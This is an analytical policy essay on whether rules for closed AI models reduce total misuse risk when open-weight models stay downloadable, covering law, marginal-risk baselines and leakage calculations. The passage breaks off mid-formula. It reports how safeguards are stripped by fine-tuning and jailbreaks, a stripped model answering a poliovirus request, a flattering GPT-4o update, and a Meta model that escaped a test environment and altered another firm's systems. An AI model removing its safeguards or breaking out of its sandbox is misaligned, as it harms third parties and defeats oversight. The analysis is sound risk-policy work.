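# Governing closed AI models while open-weight models stay available: does it still reduce total risk?

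## Which AI models do the rules reach, and which do they miss?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading AI models on servers they control and sell access to them. Other developers, most of the prominent ones Chinese, put the models themselves online, where anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change them. Governments and companies have aimed most of their safety measures at models kept on company servers. This is partial governance, in which rules or safety practices bind some developers or models but not comparable ones.

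One objection to rules for closed models is that they achieve nothing if a criminal can download a capable model, strip out its safeguards and run it in private. Requiring OpenAI to refuse that person's requests would then only move the person to another model, while the companies that follow the rules bear the cost. Whether the objection holds depends on how people behave, how capable the downloadable models are, what controls closed models have, and which models the law covers today.

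### Weights and who holds them

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to any input. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes that file. It is closed if the developer keeps the file and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a hosted model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but this hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

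People mostly alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests, which removes one of its safeguards (the measures that limit harmful use). Developers of closed models layer several safeguards, and some remain much more effective than others once the weights are public.

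Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests. This training is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals too, but users can remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in the opinion essay *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that removal sometimes takes minutes. He describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told a Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked it how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. The demonstration shows that the model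 no longer refused, but not whether its answer would have worked in a laboratory. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when well-meaning people fine-tuned a model for a harmless purpose.

Closed models have the same weakness in a milder form. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and researchers have tampered with models through the fine-tuning that some developers sell over their APIs. But the developer of a closed model can monitor these attempts and respond to them.

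Request filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into a model and what comes out, and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but a user who runs the model at home can leave the filter off.

Monitoring, identity checks and account bans work only when users reach the model through a provider's servers. The provider can then look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, ask customers who they are (banks call this "know your customer") and close the accounts of those who break the terms. A downloaded copy sends no traffic back to its developer, so the developer does not learn who is running it or for what purpose.

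These controls depend on who runs the copy of the model being used. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can filter and monitor its use and ban customers, much as OpenAI can. But its customers, unlike OpenAI's, can move to another host or a private machine and keep using the same model. How easily they can do so depends on the model's size. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialized hardware while others run on a personal device.

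The difference between closed and open-weight models is clearest when a developer needs to fix or withdraw one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch. But as Casper and colleagues stress, there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

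Developers who publish a model's weights can still forbid certain uses in the licence, but Özcan and colleagues rate such terms as weakly enforceable. They cite Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used.

Publishing a model does not undo the developer's earlier work of testing it and keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The developer can also decide not to publish. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist removal, a field Casper and colleagues describe as nascent. Publication also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can examine the model without asking permission, as independent safety researchers did with DeepSeek's R1.

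### Who makes the models and who uses them

The leading closed models at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest general capability available, are American. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as major US frontier labs. Meta has also belonged in this group since at least July, when it released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model.

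Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which trail the best closed models by some months. But in the United States, OpenAI has published gpt-oss-120b, Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and the start-up Reflection AI also works with open weights. The French company Mistral became known for its open-weight models.

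It is hard to say how many people use open-weight models because nobody can monitor their use, but download counts are large. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers publish models. In July 2025, Hugging Face held over 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues, and five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. The biggest models in that top ten were about 400 times the size of the smallest, so the list includes both systems near the frontier and ones too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

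These download counts can't be converted into market share, because one download may serve ten thousand customers, or an automated script may fetch the same file every night. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February 2026, but that figure counts people and can't be compared with downloads. MacCarthy says US start-ups and enterprises widely use Chinese open models, but he gives no figure. He and Hedlin say users choose open models for their price, the freedom to adapt them to a special task, and the ability to keep company data in-house. Most people affected by a restriction on open weights would have ordinary motives like these and would not be trying to evade the rules.

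### What the law covers in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, including foreign providers who put a model on the EU market. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three sets of duties. Copyright duties apply to every general-purpose model. Transparency duties, mainly documentation, apply to all except models under a free and open-source licence that meets the conditions of Article 53(2). Safety and security duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which cannot use the open-source exemption.

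The EU AI Act's exemption for open-weight models is narrower than many people assume. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and above that threshold developers must do the same risk assessment whether or not they publish the weights. Below it, the exemption spares developers paperwork. A model whose licence forbids some uses, as Meta's does, may not qualify for the exemption.

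The European rules are weaker once an open-weight model has been released. According to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers can hardly monitor open-weight models in use. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code instead steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code by July 2025. The leading Chinese developers also face rules at home. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues judge that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less with dangers specific to advanced models.

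In the United States the binding rules are state laws, which Tam summarizes in *United States*, published by the law firm Baker McKenzie. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Both definitions apply whether or not the weights are public. A large American company that released a frontier model's weights would therefore have the same duties in California as a closed competitor, while a smaller lab, or a foreign one that trains on less compute, would have few or none.

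Supporters of the opening objection tend to overlook how these state duties work. The objection concerns rules that turn users away, who can then download another model. A duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident governs how the company behaves, including when its own models go wrong internally, so nobody can escape it by switching models.

All federal measures in force are voluntary. By May 2026, the five labs listed by Tom's Hardware had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order for a second programme. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability that determines which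 systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The administration finalized this framework in August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, but had not published it by September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore know its scope only from leaks. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. The reporting is decent, but it predates any public text, and the final terms may differ.

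If the report is right, a model could pass the cyber threshold and still skip the review, because the order classifies models by capability while the exemption depends on how they are released. Perhaps no open-weight model passes the threshold yet. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models lack the most advanced capabilities of the top American ones, but outsiders can't check whether any would pass because the test is classified.

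On its reported terms, the federal review would not cover Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, purely because Meta plans to publish the weights. Its closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the outside testing firm had misconfigured the environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems, as Meta disclosed on August 5. MacCarthy finds the exclusion senseless. It is hard to disagree with him about testing before release, when only the developer has the weights and the usual argument that open weights are ungovernable does not yet apply.

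The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump unveiled on September 29, works through companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. They accepted four layers of control:

- internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from breaking into outside systems
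- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes a voluntary accord, which no court could enforce. Its commitments apply to the firm, so none of its four layers depends on keeping weights private, and Meta's auditors could examine Muse Spark 1.2 as easily as its predecessor. The accord covers only the six companies that signed it, all of them American, and so does not cover the makers of Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

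### How the bills in Congress would treat open weights

Several members of Congress want binding federal rules, but none of their proposals is law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they take most seriously. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

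Neither their comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), discusses open weights. For now, we have to infer how each bill would apply to open-weight models from its provisions, which treat these models very differently before and after release.

An approval gate such as MONITOR's suits open-weight models well because it applies before release, while the developer still controls every copy. A mistaken approval is more serious than it would be for a closed model, because nobody can reverse it. SAFE AI's testing also suits open-weight models, at least when the developer has offices that American evaluators can enter. However, most of SAFE AI's measures would start only after 18 months, which is long enough for open-weight models to match today's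 best closed models if they keep trailing by about as much as they have recently.

Emergency powers would be more effective against closed models than published ones. SAFE AI would allow halting orders almost at once, and the original FRONTIER bill of July would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. An order to stop service could quickly end public access to a closed model. For a published model, an order could stop the official downloads and the developer's next model but leave every existing copy running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would require companies that develop advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down. No developer can do that for weights already on other people's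 machines, so lawmakers would have to either write an exception or accept that the Act forbids publishing the models it covers.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification of them, as a critical safety incident. This definition covers the theft of a closed model's weights, but it covers almost nothing for an open-weight model, because the developer has already allowed anyone to access and modify the weights.

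Second, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harmful information that the public can get in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the kind of broad model that underlies these systems. The developer of a closed model therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a downloadable model gives the same one. The drafters had considered the opening objection and rejected it on this point, at least in the July text.

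Company size further narrows the July bill's reach. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from Amuse on X that criticizes the bill, reports that only "very large" developers would need continuing assessment by licensed outside verifiers. It puts the threshold for that tier at both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Alibaba might conceivably qualify if its affiliates are counted. A specialist lab such as Moonshot almost certainly would not, so the bill would miss it because of its size, whether or not its weights were open.

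SAFE AI would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues leave open the hardest question, which is whether that liability would cover a copy that a stranger has downloaded, fine-tuned and deployed. If it did, few companies would risk publishing a frontier model in the United States. Otherwise, companies could avoid responsibility by publishing the weights.

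The table below sorts the controls by what each depends on. Its last column describes a copy that a user has downloaded and runs privately. A hosted copy is more like a closed model for as long as the user stays with the host.

| Control | What it depends on | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Access before the release date | Works, and the developer can act on later findings | Works before publication; later findings cannot change existing copies |
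| Refusal training | A disposition stored in the weights | Holds except against jailbreaks and abuse of fine-tuning services | Comes with the file; the user can train it away |
| Request filters | Software running beside the model | Provider applies them to every request | User can leave them off |
| Monitoring | Traffic through the provider's servers | Provider can look for patterns of misuse | Developer sees nothing |
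| Identity checks | A customer account | Provider can require them | At most a check at download; copies then pass from hand to hand |
| Account bans | Power to refuse service | Provider can cut a user off, though the user may return under another name | No account to close |
| Patches | Control of the running version | Provider replaces the model for everyone | Developer can offer a new version; old ones keep working |
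| Withdrawal | Possession of all the copies | Ends access | Slows new downloads and leaves existing copies in use |
| Licence terms | Courts, and the power to cut off service | Provider can enforce them by ending access | Legal action only, against users the developer may never identify |

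## Must a rule prevent all harm to be worth having?

If a criminal can always download another model, whether rules for closed models achieve anything depends on what counts as an achievement. Public health workers had much the same argument over drugs in the 1980s. People who injected heroin were passing hepatitis B, and then HIV, to one another through shared needles, even though the law already forbade the drug. In Amsterdam, and soon in British cities, health services and drug users' groups began swapping used needles for clean ones. A needle exchange does not stop people from taking heroin, and some people never visit one. Its defenders claimed only that fewer people would catch a deadly virus than if it closed. This way of judging a policy came to be called harm reduction.

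Under a harm reduction standard, a measure succeeds if it lowers expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. A harm prevention standard is stricter, because a measure succeeds only if the harm does not occur.

The objection to partial governance depends on the prevention standard, under which a rule must stop everyone to be worth having. It is largely true that a determined person can get a capable open-weight model, but this makes the rule useless only by that standard. Under harm reduction, we would still need to know how many blocked users switch to another model, how much worse that model is and how much later they get it. The rule should be compared with a world that has the same open-weight models and no rule, rather than with a world that has no misuse, as in the objection.

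Even industries in which one failure can kill hundreds of people do not aim for zero risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A rule can lower a risk and still leave more of it than a society should accept. Rules for closed models may well be insufficient in this way, but that is an argument for adding further rules.

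A rule can also fail the test of reducing harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that AI risk management is turning into technocratic routines that suit large companies and do too little to reduce harm. A safety framework that a company publishes and then ignores would fail this test, no matter how many companies had to write one.

### When one ungoverned model might be enough

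A stronger version of the objection accepts that reducing harm is worthwhile but still concludes that partial governance is nearly worthless. It rests on a distinction from economics. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) asked how individual contributions combine into a public good, meaning something a whole community shares. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, so that if person i contributes xᵢ, the community gets X = x₁ + x₂ + …. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, which Hirshleifer (1985) wrote as X = min xᵢ in a short correction to the paper. For example, if farmers on a low island each maintain their own stretch of dyke, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and raising any other stretch doesn't help.

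Each scam prevented reduces the total harm from fraud. Suppose criminals use AI to run 10,000 successful scams a year and rules for closed models stop 1,000 of them. A thousand people keep their money, even if the other 9,000 scams still succeed. Protection against an engineered pandemic depends more on the model with the weakest safeguards, because one success could kill millions and the attacker needs only one model that will help. An open-weight model has no safeguards left once someone has trained away its refusals, and stricter filters at OpenAI do nothing to raise that minimum level of protection.

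At least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, has said something close to this. In its September 2025 safety framework, the company expects its recommended security levels to be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field applies them (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). It describes the value of some other mitigations as "significantly reduced" without broad adoption, which is weaker than calling them worthless.

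Attackers may not always find the least protected model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same when one company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. The same conditions would have to hold for raising safeguards to be pointless. First, bad actors would have to know which model will help them, but some may pick a famous model over a more capable one. Second, they would have to be able to switch easily, but moving from a closed service to an open-weight model can be relatively costly. Third, using two models together would have to be no better than using one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely because models have different strengths. If they are right, a refusal from a closed model hinders even an attacker who also has an unrestricted open-weight model. These arguments are not based on measurements of what attackers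 do.

The number of attackers matters too, even for a disaster that needs only one success. If n people each have an independent chance p of succeeding in a given year, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, 200 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so P, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 2.0%. If obstacles at the closed companies lead 50 of these people to give up, P falls to about 1.5%. The rule has then removed about a quarter of the risk, even though a single success would be as deadly as before.

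The real value of n depends partly on hardware and skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. At the frontier, this concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. But they also describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people who could never have done the work themselves. One such upload could undo much of the reduction in n.

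As for p, causing a pandemic is also a weakest-link problem for the attacker, who needs a workable design, materials, a laboratory and the skill to use it, and fails if any is missing. A model can help with some of these but cannot supply the rest, so access to an ungoverned model does not guarantee success.

Delaying criminals' access to a dangerous capability can also lower the chance of disaster. Suppose the capability carries a 2% yearly risk of disaster once criminals can use it freely, and safeguards on closed models delay that access from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028, when an open-weight model gains the same capability. The chance of a disaster by the end of 2030 would fall from 7.8% to 5.9%. If the risk stayed at 2% a year, however, the chance over a century would be about 87% with or without the delay. A delay is therefore worth most if better vaccines, screening or other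 defences reduce the yearly risk in the meantime.

The weakest-link picture is accurate when the ungoverned models alone make disaster nearly certain. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant imagines three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer only lowers it to 96%. If each developer's risk is 1%, the total is about 3%, and removing one developer cuts it by almost a third. Rules for closed models would therefore do little if each developer's risk were 80%. But if open-weight models already carried anything like that risk every year, we would probably have noticed.

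### Marginal risk, compared with what?

All these calculations measure a change in risk. The usual term is marginal risk, the risk that a release or a rule adds or removes compared with a stated baseline. It entered the debate over open weights through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open models add beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already create. An answer has to go through six steps:

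1. name the threat and who would carry it out
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the defences that exist without them
4. give evidence of the additional risk
5. consider how easily defences could adapt
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let people without expertise make pictures of a specific person, and many of those models ran on a laptop or phone.

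The judgement about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024 and needs redoing now that a Meta model has altered another company's internal systems during a test that went wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also noted that the method does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

The US government took up the idea of marginal risk the same year. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) under an order from President Biden. The report counted a risk as marginal only if publishing the weights made it greater than keeping them closed would, it exceeded what other technologies already posed, and future releases would add to what earlier ones had made public. On that basis, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions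 or to rule them out permanently, and it recommended monitoring.

Its third condition makes sense for deciding on restrictions, since no rule can recall a published model. But it also makes every release part of the baseline for the next. NTIA did add that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

How much risk a release appears to add can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that can troubleshoot a difficult step in making a toxin. Compared with a world without AI, where people had only search engines and textbooks, the release adds a lot of risk. Compared with existing models, it may add almost none if someone published a nearly equal one in March. Compared with a competitor's closed model that has the same ability, the added risk depends on how well that company's filters work, which outsiders can seldom check.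 And if rivals are likely to publish similar models by autumn, the developer might count only the risk from a few months of earlier access.

Developers often leave their choice of baseline unclear. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether the baseline excludes modern AI or includes the most dangerous models already available. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found other baselines in use, including human performance and the company's own previous model.

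Judging a new system against what already exists can be reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues point to a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. This works for railways because society has accepted their existing level of safety, which changes slowly. Society has not accepted the risk from existing AI models in the same way, and the models change every few months. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people, yet several AI companies' policies contain similar clauses.

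Expected future models are the weakest baseline. Anthropic's May 2025 policy partly adopted this baseline by counting rivals "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold. If five developers each expect someone else to publish by autumn, all five can justify publishing in spring, and a forecast that might otherwise have been wrong comes true because they acted on it.

Judging a rule for closed models means measuring the difference it makes, so the baseline has to include the open-weight models that people can get. This baseline is the wrong one for deciding whether total risk has become too high.

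### How small additions become a large total

Suppose the yearly probability of some catastrophe is 1% without AI. Developers agree to publish a model only if it raises that probability by at most a tenth of what it is with existing models available, and every release uses the full allowance. These figures are invented to show the mechanism.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added, compared with existing models | Added, compared with no AI |
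|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 5th | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |
| 20th | 6.73% | 0.61 points | 5.73 points |

All twenty developers kept to the agreement, but the risk still rose to nearly seven times its original level. If they had capped the total increase over the no-AI baseline at one percentage point, they would have had to stop at the eighth release.

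Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about open weights in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy."

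The table assumes that every release adds risk. A model that duplicates an existing one may add no misuse risk, and better defences could lower the total again. But accidents grow with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that worsen users' mental health. A second careless company puts more people at risk even if its model is no worse than the first company's.

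They also consider whether a company can excuse itself by saying the harm would have happened anyway. Their analogy is a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, any two of which would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say its own precautions would not have saved the worker. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they caused together.

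A fixed limit on total risk would address the accumulation directly, but nobody can measure the percentages in the table for real models. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They advise companies to rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, and to use risk limits to help set those thresholds. Much of the appeal of marginal risk is that it is easier to measure, but measuring it one release at a time lets total risk grow unnoticed.

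### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is this poor, it matters a lot who has to supply it. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the burden on those who want restrictions. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, that governments should restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, and that a risk estimate should count for less when confidence in it is low. It points out that society does not restrict speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm, and that holding open models behind the frontier would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies.

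In August 2025 its author wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend after this year's intrusions, at least for cyberattacks. But the argument about confidence doesn't depend on it. If a government had banned every technology that nobody had proved safe, it would have banned most technologies.

Waiting for firm evidence before restricting a model is dangerous because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA recognized in 2024 that the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after the model is out. Özcan and colleagues also warn against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe so far for evidence of safety.

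Uncertainty about a model's risks is easier to handle when a decision can be reversed. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them as a precaution. It could have relaxed them if later tests had shown they were unnecessary. A developer who publishes a model's weights under the same uncertainty cannot add the protections afterwards.

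The irreversibility of a release strengthens the case for testing models first, including fine-tuned versions, and for releasing them in stages. It does not justify waiting forever, because each month of delay deprives researchers, hospitals and small companies of some benefit, and the dominance of a few firms may itself be hard to reverse. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts mandatory independent evaluation and a documented release decision if necessary. The remaining dispute is over what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. For models near the frontier and for dangers that could kill on a large scale, I would then put the burden of proof on the developer, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, cannot be undone.

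Rules for closed models need less evidence to justify them than a ban on publishing weights does, because a mistaken rule does harm mainly while it is in force. A legislature can repeal the rule, and a company can loosen a filter overnight.

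## How can the effect on total risk be calculated?

A rule for closed models reduces misuse through the people it turns away. Some of them give up, and others carry on with an open-weight model. The harm avoided is what the blocked users would have done with the closed model, minus what the switchers still do with the open one:

Harm avoided = N × b × (p_c − s × p_o)

N is the number of times a year that people try to use closed models to cause harm. Safeguards block a share b of these attempts, and a share s of the blocked users switch to an open-weight model. The expected harm per attempt is p_c with a closed model and p_o with an open-weight one.

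The figures in this example are invented. People make 70 harmful attempts a year on closed models, and each causes 0.2 units of harm on average, so the total without a rule is 14 units. The rule blocks 60% of the attempts, or 42. An attempt with an open model causes only 0.1 units, because the model is less capable.

| Blocked users who switch | Harm per attempt with the open model | Harm avoided | Harm remaining |
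|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 | 14.0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | −2.1 | 16.1 |

The objection that a criminal can always download another model applies to the fourth row, where everyone switches and the substitute is just as good. If only one of those conditions holds, the rule still avoids 4.2 units. In the last row, the rule increases total risk because it pushes people towards a more dangerous substitute. That could happen if the open model were nearly as capable as the closed one and its users could run it all day without being monitored or losing an account.

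The formula holds developers' behaviour fixed. If a rule changed which models companies publish, it would change p_o as well.

### Leakage

Economists who study pollution have long made the same calculation. When a government regulates only some factories, part of the production moves to the unregulated ones, and the pollution that moves with it is called leakage. In the formula above, the leakage rate is s × p_o / p_c, the share of the blocked harm that happens through open models instead. It is 25% in the first row of the table and 50% in the second. If leakage exceeds 100%, partial control increases total harm. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes this as more than a ton of carbon dioxide emitted elsewhere for every ton cut at home.

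Leakage can be substantial without cancelling out a policy's effect. For steel under the European Union's emissions trading scheme, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative leakage estimates of 25–30%, or much higher. Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a carbon market for California's electricity that exempted producers in other states. The simulated market achieved about a third of the emissions reduction that full coverage would have, at more than twice the cost per ton.

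Whether partial regulation reduces total emissions can depend on whether it covers the cleaner or the dirtier producers. Fowlie shows that when it covers the cleaner ones, emissions can end up higher than with no regulation at all. In AI, the dirtier model is the one that does more harm per attempt. As long as the best closed models would be more useful to criminals than the best open ones, rules on closed models cover the dirtier side of the market, and leakage from switching alone stays below 100%.

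### What the averages hide

The formula uses the average harm per blocked user, but the users who switch may be the most dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of the 42 blocked users are experts, who would each cause 0.6 units of harm with a closed model and 0.3 with an open one. The other 32 are novices, who would each cause 0.075 and 0.0375. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1. If all the experts switch and all the novices give up, only 24% of blocked users have switched, and the formula gives 7.4 units of harm avoided. The correct figure is 5.4, because the experts still cause 3 units of harm with open models. A low switching rate can therefore be misleading unless we also know who switched.

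Harm per attempt is itself a product of other quantities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm from cybercrime as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, they put the extra harm from public access through an API at $67.9 billion a year. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

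- 2 for open weights
- 1 for a public API
- 0.45 to 0.60 for an API with safety filters, depending on the attacker's skill
- 0.001 to 0.09 for an API that admits only vetted customers

Filters reduce the extra harm by $28.6 billion, to $39.3 billion. But these factors describe only one model. If half the blocked harm shifted to open-weight models, the net reduction would be $14.3 billion.

None of these figures is a measurement. Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors themselves, without a source, and offer them as targets for an audit. They also counted no benefit to defenders. The inputs are also uncertain. For example, they estimated the chance of taking over a company's network at 60% from tests on a simulated network, but at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of the separate steps.

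A sevenfold error in harm per attempt would make any estimate in dollars useless. It matters less for the proportion of harm that a rule removes, which is b × (1 − s × p_o / p_c), because the errors cancel if the estimates for closed and open models are both seven times too high. Comparing open and closed models on the same tasks is therefore more useful than further refining a forecast of the damage that either could do.

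Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73% of the $67.9 billion to low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing and ordinary malware. If that were right, most of the harm would come from the people a model's refusal is most likely to discourage. But they chose this split so that the parts of their baseline would add up to a published estimate of global cybercrime, and they say it is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

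### Adding delay

The calculation so far covers a single year. Open-weight models improve, so next year's p_o may equal this year's p_c, but by then the best closed models will have improved too. Total risk can therefore rise even as the rule prevents more harm. If p_o and p_c both double in the invented example and half the blocked users switch, the rule avoids 12.6 units of harm instead of 6.3, but 15.4 units remain, more than the 14 there would have been a year earlier with no rule.

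For a rare disaster, the more useful quantity is time. Take again a capability that carries a hazard, or yearly risk, of 2% once attackers can use it freely and none before. If safeguards delay free access by d years, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is:

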